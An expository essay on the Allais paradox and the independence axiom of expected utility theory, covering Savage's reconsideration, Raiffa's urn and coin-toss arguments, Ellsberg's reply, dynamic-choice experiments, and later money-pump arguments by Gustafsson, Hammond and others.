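# Raiffa's money pump against Allais preferences and the defense of independence

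## The Allais choices and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice among options whose results depend on chance. A person gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s by deriving this rule from a few conditions on preferences. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people, including some experts, violate the theory. Their answers break a condition called the independence axiom, and people have disputed ever since whether a rational person must obey it. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician and a founder of decision analysis, gave a well-known defense of the axiom in *Decision Analysis* (1968).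 He argued that someone who holds to the Allais answers will pay and get nothing in return when the decision unfolds over time. Later authors turned his argument into a money pump, a known series of offers through which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for what it could have kept for free.

### The choices

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of outcomes, each with its probability. Allais stated his problem in French francs. In the dollar version that Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, uses, the four lotteries are these:

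| | $5M | $1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | – | 100% | – |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| L4 | 10% | – | 90% |

A person chooses first between L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4. Many people prefer L1, the sure million, to L2, and prefer L4, which has the larger prize, to L3. These are called Allais preferences.

Allais circulated a questionnaire in 1952 but did not publish the results until 1979. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reports that 46% of the answers to this problem went against expected utility theory. Across five studies from 1968 to 1979, which varied the amounts and sometimes the probabilities, the rate ranged from 27% to 61% and was mostly near the lower end. The 61% comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had adjusted their numbers to bring out the effect. People who depart from the theory mostly choose L1 with L4 and seldom L2 with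 L3, an imbalance one would not expect from mere carelessness.

No assignment of utilities yields both answers. Write u for the utility function and take the two preferences in turn:

L1 over L2: u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.89 u(1M) + 0.01 u(0), hence 0.11 u(1M) > 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0).

L4 over L3: 0.10 u(5M) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M) + 0.89 u(0), hence 0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M).

The two conclusions contradict each other. A strong dislike of risk does not reconcile them, because the argument holds whatever the shape of u. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning a million has utility 1, choosing L1 requires the utility of five million to be below 1.1, and choosing L4 requires it to be above 1.1.

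### What independence requires, and what it does

The algebra shows that the answers conflict with the theory as a whole. To find the part of the theory responsible, split each lottery in two. Let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An 11% chance of playing G amounts to a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing, so the four lotteries become:

| | 11% part | 89% part |
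|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | G | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | nothing |
| L4 | G | nothing |

The two options in each pair have the same 89% part, and in both pairs the 11% part is a choice between a sure million and G. Someone with Allais preferences chooses the million when the 89% part pays a million, but chooses G when it pays nothing.

The independence axiom forbids this. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, states the condition in a form that amounts to this: whoever prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, so long as the remaining probability goes to the same Z in both cases. In symbols, for all lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability p above zero,

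X ≻ Y implies pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Put the sure million for X, G for Y and 0.11 for p. Anyone who prefers the million to G must then prefer L1 to L2 and L3 to L4. Anyone who prefers G must choose L2 and L4. Indifference between the million and G offers no escape, since the matching condition for indifference makes both pairs a tie.

The split assumes that a person treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final odds. The answers could therefore violate that assumption rather than independence. Mongin points out that the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that most theorists blame independence partly because rival theories are easier to build if one keeps the assumption about combining odds.

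Independence matters because the proof that a rational agent maximizes expected utility depends on it. The proof's other conditions are that preferences rank all lotteries consistently and that the ranking has no sudden jumps. Given those conditions, a person finds some chance of winning $5M, and otherwise nothing, exactly as good as a sure million. Suppose that chance is 95%. Independence then lets us replace the million with that gamble wherever the million appears, without changing the lottery's place in the person's ranking. L1 becomes a 95% chance of $5M. L2 becomes a 10% chance plus 95% of 89%, or 94.55%. In the same way, L3 becomes a 10.45% chance, while L4 stays at 10%. Each lottery is now reduced to its equivalent chance of the best prize, which is its expected utility. This person should therefore choose L1 over L2 and L3 over L4. Without independence, the replacement isn't justified.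 The essay *On The Independence Axiom* notes that one can still assign each lottery a number and choose by it, but the number need not be a probability-weighted average of utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. They mixed classes of equally good lotteries rather than the lotteries themselves, which makes sense only if independence already holds, as Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Jacob Marschak, John Nash, Herman Rubin and Norman Dalkey made the condition explicit at the end of the 1940s. The economist Paul Samuelson, at first a sceptic, then supplied the argument its defenders still use. Left shoes gain value from right shoes because one can own both, but someone who receives prize X in a lottery will not also receive prize Z, so Z should have no bearing on whether X is better than Y.

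### Allais's case and Savage's second thoughts

Mongin shows from the proceedings of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais meant his choices to challenge expected utility as a standard of rationality, though textbooks often present them as an experiment that refuted a theory of behavior. Hardly anyone at the conference defended expected utility as a description of real people. Samuelson had openly given that up and defended only its "normative interest", and Allais replied that the one remaining question was whether a rational man should follow expected utility.

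Allais argued that an axiom system cannot settle what rationality is, since one can ask of each axiom whether a rational person must accept it. He would require only that people's preferences form an order, that they use objective probabilities where these exist, and that they never prefer a lottery that offers a worse chance of reaching every level of gain. These requirements do not imply expected utility. His opponents would have found this list as arbitrary as he found their axioms, so he turned to the choices that prudent people who understand probability well actually make.

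Allais gave two reasons for their answers. First, a careful person may value the certainty of a large sum for its own sake, and only L1 offers certainty. When every option is a long shot, as with L3 and L4, the same person can reasonably choose the bigger prize. His second, more fundamental reason was that the chances in a lottery complement one another, so a person cannot weigh each one separately. In L2, the 1% chance of nothing is the only risk in an otherwise certain gain, whereas in L4 it only raises the chance of nothing from 89% to 90%. This directly addresses Samuelson's argument. Allais agreed that the prizes exclude one another after the draw, but the person chooses before the draw, when all of them are still possible.

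Mongin concludes that these reasons are enough to show that the Allais chooser is not irrational, but not enough to show that the person who maximizes expected utility is. That seems a fair assessment of the reasons themselves, though it leaves open whether the people who hold them would still do so after scrutiny. Paul Slovic and Tversky tried to find out in 1974. They gave subjects a written argument against the answers they had just chosen and then asked them to choose again; 17 of 29 ended up with the Allais answers. In a companion experiment, other subjects graded the arguments before choosing. Their grades tended to favor Allais, but their choices favored independence. These results suggest that reflection does not reliably move people toward either side.

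Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended expected utility to cases without given probabilities, gave the Allais answers when Allais put the choices to him over lunch at the Paris conference. *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs how he changed his mind. He imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes within a pair, so he set them aside. On tickets 1 to 11, L1 and L3 both pay the smaller prize; L2 and L4 both pay nothing on ticket 1 and the larger prize on the other ten. Considering only those eleven tickets, Savage preferred the sure prize. He therefore kept L1 and switched from L4 to L3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although L4 still attracted him.

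The idea behind independence is what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage offered the principle as informal support for his formal axiom P2, under which, if two options give the same result in some event, that result cannot affect the choice between them.

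The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen objected that Savage had picked a convenient set of tickets. If L4's ten winning tickets are numbered 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, the odds stay the same, but the two choices no longer look alike. Mongin accepts the objection, but it is weaker than it appears. Someone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities must regard the two versions of L4 as equally good, so for such a person Savage needs just one arrangement in which the choices match. Fishburn and Wakker show that the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent for lotteries with known probabilities.

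A harder question is why the ticket view should win. Savage explained his sense of "error" with the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, since the total of $2,228.41 feels hardly different, until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Dietrich and colleagues observe that in neither case did Savage say what makes one comparison correct and the other mistaken. He reported which preference he could stand behind. A reader who goes through the same exercise and still wants L4 does not share Savage's reaction, but has broken no rule of his reasoning.

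### When is nothing the same as nothing?

Another reply is that people with Allais preferences violate no axiom. Someone who takes L2 and draws the losing ticket has given up a sure million and will regret it, whereas someone who takes L4 and loses was probably going to lose anyway. If "$0 after giving up a sure million" is a worse outcome than plain "$0", then the 11% parts of L2 and L4 are different gambles, and independence does not constrain the two choices.

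How much worse the disappointed zero must be than plain nothing depends on the utility of five million. If plain nothing has utility 0, a million has utility 1 and five million has utility 1.5, then L4 beats L3, as the Allais pattern requires. For L1 to beat L2 as well, the disappointed zero must have a utility below −4, so the pang of missing the million must be more than four times as large as the gain from receiving it. If five million has a utility of only 1.2, a disappointed zero below −1 is enough. Some people may feel this way, but choosing L1 and L4 does not establish that they do.

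Raiffa raised this escape in 1968 and acknowledged that under it "no longer is zero the same as zero". A few years later, Tversky objected more bluntly that if outcomes may be redescribed whenever a choice violates an axiom, no choice can count against the axiom, and the axiom gives no guidance. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, add that the usual account is incomplete. A person prone to regret who took L1 should also feel regret if one of the ten tickets that would have paid five million under L2 is drawn. Once such feelings are counted for every outcome, it is unclear which lottery they favor overall.

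Some philosophers have proposed limits on when outcomes count as different. John Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, while James Dreier's test is whether the person actually prefers one. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits and accepts that any behavior can then be made to fit expected utility theory. For him the theory describes how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, and was never meant to predict choices about money. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* likewise defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

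On that definition, a person who truly dreads the disappointment does not have Allais preferences in the relevant sense, and so does not need to answer an argument for independence. The argument must address someone who says that zero is the same outcome whichever lottery it comes from, that no feeling of loss affects their choices, and that L1 and L4 are still the right ones.

### Raiffa's stake in the axiom

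Raiffa came to independence through statistics. In the early 1950s he was teaching the standard methods at Columbia, significance tests and confidence intervals, and losing faith in them. He recalled in a conversation with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, that he then came across a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff containing the sure-thing principle, an axiom Chernoff credited to Rubin. "I embraced it wholeheartedly," Raiffa said, and he called the implications "devastating".

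Raiffa's example was a sample of nine failures followed by one success. One investigator had planned to stop after ten trials, another to stop at the first success. If the chance of success is p, that exact sequence has probability p(1 − p)⁹ under either plan, so Raiffa thought both investigators should draw the same conclusion. The standard tests give them different answers because the tests also take account of samples that could have occurred but did not. Under the sure-thing principle, those samples are irrelevant. This led him to abandon most of what he had taught, and he came to believe that one should assign personal probabilities to the unknown and maximize expected utility.

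In his memoir *Decision Analysis*, which shares its main title with his 1968 book, Raiffa (2002) again credits Rubin's principle for this "religious-like conversion". Savage's treatise only confirmed it. His colleagues at Columbia were so hostile to personal probabilities that he kept his views to himself for some years. Allais thought that a prize one might have won should affect the choice among the prizes still available. Accepting this would have brought back the kind of reasoning Raiffa had rejected in statistics. In 1968 he responded by letting chance settle the 89% part first and only then asking the person to choose.

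## Raiffa's argument from choices spread over time

### Two questions about an urn

Raiffa imagined an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. A person draws one ball at random. If it is orange, the person receives a fixed prize, Q. If it is white, the person chooses between a sure million and the gamble G, a 10/11 chance of $5M. Lotito reconstructs the argument with a timetable. At 8:55 the person announces what they will choose if the ball is white, at 9:00 they draw, and at 9:05, if the ball is white, they choose. Raiffa's two questions were these:

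1. If the ball is white, does the choice between the million and G depend on what Q was?
2. Would the announcement at 8:55 differ from the choice at 9:05?

He thought the answer to both questions should be no. By 9:05 the person can no longer win Q, so its size seems irrelevant. The draw also gives the person no reason to revise the announcement, which only covered what to do after a white ball.

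Answering "no" to both questions rules out the Allais pattern. When Q is a million, announcing the million amounts to choosing L1, and announcing G to choosing L2. When Q is nothing, the same announcements amount to choosing L3 and L4. A person with Allais preferences therefore announces the million in the first case and G in the second. If the 9:05 choice always matches the announcement, this person takes the million after missing a prize of a million, but takes G after missing a prize of nothing. The choice then depends on Q, which contradicts the first "no".

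So anyone with Allais preferences must answer yes to at least one of the two questions. Answering yes to the first means giving up separability, the principle that each choice should depend only on what can still happen. The economist Mark Machina defends Allais preferences this way. Answering yes to the second means giving up dynamic consistency, which is choosing at a later point what one planned to choose there. Someone who would take the million at 9:05 whatever Q was departs from their plan when Q is nothing, because they announced G at 8:55. Someone who would always take G departs from their plan when Q is a million, because in that case they announced the million.

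Raiffa mentioned a similar example by his Harvard colleague Robert Schlaifer, which was published in 1969. Lotito also points to a 1959 version by Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory. A worksheet for *Choice and Chance*, a Harvard course on the mathematics of decision making, has a version without the timetable. Each white ball in an urn has two payoffs, left and right, and the student must pick a side before drawing. The instructor then adds an orange ball with the same payoff on both sides and asks whether the student would now switch. The Allais choices require eleven white balls. Ten pay $1M on the left and $5M on the right, and one pays $1M on the left and nothing on the right. Adding 89 orange balls that pay $1M on both sides turns left and right into L1 and L2. If the orange balls pay nothing, the sides become L3 and L4.

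This static version resembles Savage's ticket argument, and Allais could again answer that the person chooses before the draw. Raiffa's timetable makes that answer harder to give, because at 9:05 the draw is over and the 89% chance that made L1 a certainty no longer exists. Allais's reason may justify the announcement, but a defender must explain why the person should still act on it ten minutes later, or why it doesn't matter if they don't.

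The urn argument has two gaps. First, a person who is indifferent between the million and G at 9:05 has no reason to depart from either announcement, and the Allais preferences do not exclude such indifference, as Gustafsson notes in his 2020 paper. Second, a change of mind does not by itself involve any loss. Raiffa's second argument, which uses a coin and payments, addresses both gaps.

### How people choose before and after a draw

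Experiments can show which "no" answer people with such preferences tend to violate, though not which answers a rational person should give. Most of these experiments use a close relative of the Allais problem called the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a sure prize to a larger, risky one, but switch to the risky one when the chance of winning each is reduced in the same proportion. L3 and L4 reduce the chances of getting the sure million and G in this way, since each offers an 11% chance of one of them and otherwise nothing.

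In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) divided the possible explanations of the effect among four principles of dynamic choice and tested each principle with real money. They found a violation of timing independence, the principle that it should make no difference whether a person commits to a choice before a chance event or makes it afterwards. Raiffa's second question was whether this timing makes a difference, and it did affect their subjects' choices.

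*Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) reports a later experiment on the first question, run at Nottingham with 377 people, mostly students. Everyone who reached the choice could take £8 for sure or an 80% chance of £14. One group chose straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with no prize. For a third group, only one of the eight squares was a losing one, but they had to pick six different squares. The second and third groups each had a 25% chance of reaching the choice, so the third group faced a longer process but the same overall risk. Each person made only one decision, for real money, because paying people for one of several tasks at random would have added another lottery.

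If people ignore risks they have already survived, all three groups should choose alike. On Machina's view, the survivors should gamble more often than the first group, since they still weigh the choice as part of the whole lottery they started with. The researchers also considered the psychological hypothesis that survivors should gamble less often, because people who have just been lucky feel good and don't want to push their luck.

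Of the 162 people who had to pick one square, 50 survived, as did 46 of the 167 who had to pick six. Across all three groups, about half of those who chose took the gamble, and the groups did not differ significantly (chi-squared 0.67, with about 6 needed for significance at the 5% level). The small differences fitted neither rival theory. The group with no earlier risk gambled most, contrary to Machina's prediction, and people who had survived six picks gambled more than those who had survived one, contrary to the luck hypothesis.

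With no more than 50 choices in each group, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The missed branch also always paid nothing, so the experiment did not test whether people choose differently after missing a large prize, which is the case that matters for L1 and L2. Still, the two experiments together suggest that people who show these preferences depart from their plans more often than they base their choices on a prize they missed. If so, Raiffa's argument applies to them, since it was aimed at people who depart from their plans.

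Raiffa's step from announcements to lotteries assumes that people judge a staged lottery by its final odds. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested this assumption, dynamic consistency and separability on the same subjects, and found that violations of the assumption depend heavily on the size of the probabilities. A person may therefore change their answer because the problem has been split into stages, even if they value the prizes as before. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa compared standard presentations of several problems, including one of Ellsberg's, with presentations that direct attention to the cases where the choice affects the result. Much of the anomalous behavior came from people choosing differently under the two presentations. Raiffa's 9:05 question directs attention in a similar way. A defender of expected utility can say that it helps people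 see the problem clearly, and a defender of Allais can reply that it hides a feature they had good reason to care about.

### The coin toss with payments

In Raiffa's second argument, a fair coin decides which of the Allais choices a person faces. After heads they choose between L1 and L2, and after tails between L3 and L4. In each case they can have the option they like less for free, or pay a small fee, say $1,000, for the one they prefer. If a person with Allais preferences strictly prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, some fee is small enough that they would pay it in either case, for L1 after heads and for L4 after tails.

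Now work out the odds as they stand before the toss. Paying gives half of L1 and half of L4:

- $5M: ½ × 10% = 5%
- $1M: ½ × 100% = 50%
- nothing: ½ × 90% = 45%

Never paying gives half of L2 and half of L3:

- $5M: ½ × 10% = 5%
- $1M: ½ × 89% + ½ × 11% = 50%
- nothing: ½ × 1% + ½ × 89% = 45%

The person who pays is $1,000 poorer and has the same chance of each prize as someone who never pays. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the coin gives the million and G the same chance of appearing with each version of the 89% part, whichever pair of options the person takes.

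The argument also closes the first gap in the urn argument. The person chooses between complete lotteries before any ball or ticket is drawn, so the argument needs only the Allais preferences and doesn't depend on how the person would choose between just the million and G.

Gustafsson turns the example into a general argument that such preferences are irrational. Its assumptions are:

- Someone who strictly prefers X to Y would still prefer X if every outcome in it were very slightly worse. This is what makes the person willing to pay a fee.
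- If the outcomes of two options can be paired, equal probability with equal probability, so that one option is better in every pair, one should prefer that option. This is equiprobable dominance.
- A rational person does not follow a plan when they could follow another plan that they prefer.
- Rational preferences never force a person to break a requirement of rationality.

By the third assumption, a person with Allais preferences must pay if the coin lands heads and must also pay if it lands tails. But before the toss, the same assumption rules out planning to pay in both cases, because never paying offers the same prizes at the same odds without the fee. The person cannot meet both requirements, so by the last assumption the preferences are at fault.

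Equiprobable dominance is the easiest of these to grant. It doesn't require anyone to tolerate risk, because the worse option has at least as high a chance of every bad result. Gustafsson points out that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle. The lottery with the fee also fails Allais's own test of rationality, since it offers a worse chance of reaching every level of gain. He could hardly defend the payments, then, by saying that he likes the gamble they produce.

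One might object that the person never chooses between the two plans, because the coin toss comes first. Gustafsson replies that a plan covers choices still to come, and that in any case one could add a choice at the start between facing the coin and receiving the lottery with the fee. Someone who would pay after either result gets that same lottery by facing the coin. Foresight does not help in the original version, since the person has nothing to decide before the coin lands.

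The third assumption, which applies to the person both before and after the toss, raises a harder problem. After heads, it implies that they should choose L1 over L2 because they prefer L1 when they consider those two lotteries alone. But they might also remember that the coin could have landed tails, and that never paying was the better plan. Treating this as irrelevant requires applying separability to the coin, just as the first "no" applies it to the orange balls. The coin toss shows how Allais preferences can cost a person money, but the argument still relies on the assumption that Machina rejects.

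### The 1961 version and Ellsberg's reply

Raiffa had already used a coin in this way in 1961, in a dispute about unknown probabilities. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) had described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a $100 bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". A yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair, so these choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle much as the Allais choices do.

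In a published comment, Raiffa reported that most of his students chose this way and that many refused to change their minds when he pointed out the conflict. He had felt drawn to the same choices. To weaken their confidence, he offered them two options. Under option A, the person bets on red if a coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under option B, the person bets on black if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. These students like A's bet better whichever way the coin falls, so it seems they should prefer A. But Raiffa wrote that "something must give", because each option wins on exactly one side of the coin whatever color the ball is, so both are a 50% chance of $100.

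Daniel Ellsberg rejected the step Raiffa thought safest, the claim that A was better "by strict dominance". In his doctoral thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, Ellsberg agreed that the options offer the same odds and said he was therefore indifferent between them, though he still preferred each of A's bets when it was offered alone. He replied that in Raiffa's own textbook with Duncan Luce, one act dominates another only if it does at least as well in every state of the world. A does not, because if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, B wins and A loses. Ellsberg admitted that Raiffa's wider notion of dominance was plausible and that he would once have accepted it.

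The fee in the 1968 argument makes this reply harder to defend. In the 1961 version, neither option was worse than the other, so Ellsberg could call them equally good and say no more. If A's bets carry a small fee, he must rank A below B and then say whether he would pay the fee once the coin has landed.

A related passage in the thesis suggests that he might not. Ellsberg imagines a statistician who would pay $30 for a bet with unknown odds and $40 for one with known odds. The statistician would also pay $40 for whichever of two bets with unknown odds a coin toss selects, since the toss makes the overall odds known. Ellsberg writes that after seeing which bet the coin has selected, the statistician need not pay even 10 cents to exchange it for the bet with known odds. So how a person came by a bet can affect its value to them, which again denies separability.

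Economists have long discussed this second use of the coin, as protection against unknown odds. If an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, a person can toss a coin to decide which color to bet on, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the proportion. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, reports that economists widely accept this as a reason not to pay extra for an urn known to be half red. He raises three objections. First, people in Ellsberg's experiment never got to choose both the urn and the color, so they could not use the coin. Second, one can judge the toss for each ball that might be drawn, which gives a known 50% chance, or for each side of the coin, which leaves the person with an unknown bet either way, and Saito considers both legitimate. Third, the person has to abide by the result of the toss.

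*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) explains that otherwise a person who dislikes unknown odds may want to toss the coin again each time it lands, without end. In the Allais case all the odds are known, so Saito's first objection does not apply, but the other two do. A person can value the coin toss by its overall odds or by what each side of the coin offers, and someone who adopts the better plan before the toss still has to carry it out afterwards.

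### Worse odds without a certain loss

Ellsberg's point about states of the world applies to the version with payments as well. Let 100 numbered tickets settle the lotteries, arranged as in Savage's treatment, and compare the two plans case by case:

| Coin | Tickets | Probability | Pays each time | Never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.5% | $1M − fee | nothing |
| Heads | 2–11 | 5% | $1M − fee | $5M |
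| Heads | 12–100 | 44.5% | $1M − fee | $1M |
| Tails | 1 | 0.5% | nothing − fee | $1M |
| Tails | 2–11 | 5% | $5M − fee | $1M |
| Tails | 12–100 | 44.5% | nothing − fee | nothing |

In 89% of cases the person who pays loses exactly the fee. In another 5.5% they do much worse than if they had never paid, and in the remaining 5.5% they do much better. If the coin lands tails and ticket 7 comes up, for example, paying $1,000 for L4 has made them almost $4M richer. For each case in which paying brings a large gain, an equally likely case on the other side of the coin brings an equally large loss, apart from the fee. Equiprobable dominance therefore rules out the payments, but statewise dominance does not, because it applies only when one option gives a better result however chance turns out.

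Renumbering the tickets would not help, because after heads L2 sometimes pays nothing while L1 always pays a million, so some cases must favor the person who paid. The person with Allais preferences has made a bad bargain, but an exploiter who supplied the lotteries would be taking a risk and could not count on a quick profit. The difference between the two plans varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about $1.27M, so at $1,000 a round it would take about 1.6 million rounds for the accumulated fees to equal one standard deviation of the total.

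Whether this is a money pump depends on what counts as paying for something one could have kept for free. The person could have had the same odds for free, but not the same prize in every state. In a 2020 paper, Gustafsson counted the example as a money pump so long as the fee went to an exploiter. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he withdraws that label from the example and from both of Raiffa's cases, because in some states the person ends up no worse off than if they had refused all the offers. He repairs the argument by adding an offer before the coin toss that a person who foresees the later payments will pay to accept.

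## Later versions that catch an agent who looks ahead

### A switch the player moves twice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, described a simple pump in which the agent loses money whatever the outcome. At noon the agent rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends without a prize. Otherwise a switch with two settings, A and B, determines what happens at 12:05. On setting A the agent receives $24,000. On setting B the agent receives $27,000 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Before the roll, A therefore offers a 34% chance of $24,000 and B a 33% chance of $27,000.

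Suppose the player prefers B at those long odds but would prefer the sure $24,000 after surviving the roll, and will pay a penny to act on either preference. The switch starts at A. The player pays a penny before noon to move it to B and, if the game continues, another penny to move it back to A. Someone who never touched the switch would get the same prize in every case and be a penny or two richer.

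The pump works only on a naive agent, one that picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent reasons back from the end to predict its later choices, then picks the best course given those choices. It would foresee moving the switch back to A, realize that paying the first penny would gain it nothing, and leave the switch alone. It therefore pays nothing, though it also misses the 33% chance of $27,000 that it wanted.

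An exploiter can get money from a sophisticated agent only by selling it protection from its own later choices. Suppose the switch starts at B, and moving it to A after the roll is free. The agent foresees that it will move the switch, so it will pay a penny before noon to have the switch locked at B. It could have kept B for free by leaving the switch alone.

### Paying to call off the offers

Gustafsson repairs Raiffa's coin toss in the same way in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In a dollar version of his case, the agent starts with a holding that becomes L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer the agent a swap of L3 for L4, or of L2 for L1, at a price of $2. Before the toss, the agent can pay the exploiter $1 not to offer either swap. The agent knows this from the start, and its Allais preferences are strong enough that it would pay $2 for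 either swap.

Reasoning back from the end, the agent sees that if it refuses the $1 offer it will pay $2 whichever way the coin lands. It then compares its possible courses as they stand before the toss:

| Course | $5M | $1M | Nothing | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 5% | 50% | 45% | $0 |
| Pay at the start | 5% | 50% | 45% | $1 |
| Refuse at the start, then swap | 5% | 50% | 45% | $2 |

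The agent prefers the top row, but it predicts that it won't refuse the swaps. It must then choose between losing $1 and losing $2 at the same odds, so it pays $1.

The agent pays this dollar and keeps its original holding, so it is exactly $1 poorer in every state than if it had refused everything. In Raiffa's version, the fee buys a different lottery. The exploiter takes no risk, since the deal ends before the coin lands and nobody has to supply L4 or L1.

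The argument has four main premises:

- **Separability.** After the toss, the agent ignores the side of the coin that didn't come up.
- **Reasoning back from the end.** Before the toss, the agent predicts those choices and takes them as given.
- **Equiprobable dominance.** The agent prefers losing $1 to losing $2 when the odds of every prize are the same.
- **A strict preference survives a small fee.** Some people might care only about things that come in whole units, and for them Gustafsson suggests a fee that falls due only with some probability.

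He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to do this in even one possible situation. It therefore doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such an exploiter.

Reasoning back from the end often requires an agent to predict rational choices at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. This is a known weakness, because an agent that has just made a mistake may have little reason to trust its next choice. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem. If refusing the $1 offer were rational, the agent could reach the swaps without having made a mistake, so it would still choose rationally there and could predict that it would. It would then pay $2, which makes refusing worse than accepting. Refusing is therefore irrational, and accepting ends the sequence.

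### Hammond's theorem and the pump built on it

The economist Peter Hammond defended independence in 1988 without relying on payments. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates and extends the result. Hammond considers all finite decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events with a consequence at the end of each path. He asks when one set of preferences can explain behavior in every tree, and in whatever remains of a tree partway through, as the avoidance of regrettable consequences. He counts a consequence as regrettable if it comes from a mistake the agent could have foreseen, such as overpaying for Savage's car radio, but not if it is just bad luck.

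The step that yields independence needs only a small tree. With probability p the agent gets to choose between X and Y, and otherwise it receives Z. Seen from the start, the agent is choosing between two lotteries:

pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z.

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to make the later choice that gives it whichever of the two lotteries it prefers. Separability requires it to choose between X and Y as it would if Z had never been possible. The same choice can meet both requirements only if the agent ranks the two lotteries in the same order as X and Y, which is what independence requires. Raiffa's urn is an example of this tree in which X is the million, Y is the gamble G and Z is the orange-ball prize.

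Hammond proves that an agent can meet his conditions in every tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and obey both independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Expected utility theory also requires continuity. Without that assumption, someone could always minimize the chance of the worst of three outcomes, and maximize the chance of the best one only to break ties. This person meets all of Hammond's conditions, yet no single utility function represents their preferences.

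A sophisticated agent with Allais preferences can object that Hammond assumes too much. Hammond requires agents to carry out the plan they like best at the start, but a sophisticated agent picks the best plan it expects to carry out. Hammond's theorem shows that these plans can differ, but not that the agent loses anything as a result. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) criticizes Hammond's argument and offers a related one based on a sure loss. Gustafsson builds a similar pump on Hammond's tree.

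Suppose an agent prefers a sure million to G, but prefers L4 to L3. It holds L4, which gives it an 11% chance of playing G. If that chance comes up, an exploiter will offer it the million in exchange for G. The agent would accept, which would turn its L4 into L3. At the start, the exploiter offers to cancel this exchange for $1, and the agent pays because it prefers L4 minus $1 to L3. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept L4 for free and been a dollar better off in every state. This pump doesn't need equiprobable dominance.

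The pump requires a direct preference between the million and G, which Allais preferences do not supply. If the agent prefers the million, the pump just described works. If it prefers G, the exploiter can start from L1 instead. The agent would then foresee exchanging its million for G and ending up with L2, so it would pay $1 to keep L1. An indifferent agent has no reason to make either exchange, so the pump fails.

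With more assumptions, Gustafsson can catch the indifferent agent too. The exploiter reduces every outcome of G by a dollar. If preferences are transitive, the agent strictly prefers the million to this reduced gamble. But an agent who would pay $2 to swap L3 for L4 still prefers an 11% chance of the reduced gamble to L3, so the exploiter can use the reduced gamble in place of G. An agent who cannot compare the million with G would still escape, and ruling out such an agent requires assuming completeness. The coin toss requires neither the reduced gamble nor these extra assumptions.

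### What the pumps prove about independence

The two pumps support different versions of the axiom, which Gustafsson distinguishes in his 2020 paper:

| Version | Argument for it |
|---|---|
| If pX + (1 − p)U ≻ pY + (1 − p)U, then pY + (1 − p)V is not preferred to pX + (1 − p)V | Coin-toss pump |
| If X ≻ Y, then pY + (1 − p)Z is not preferred to pX + (1 − p)Z | Pump on Hammond's tree |
| If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z | Pump on Hammond's tree, with completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle |

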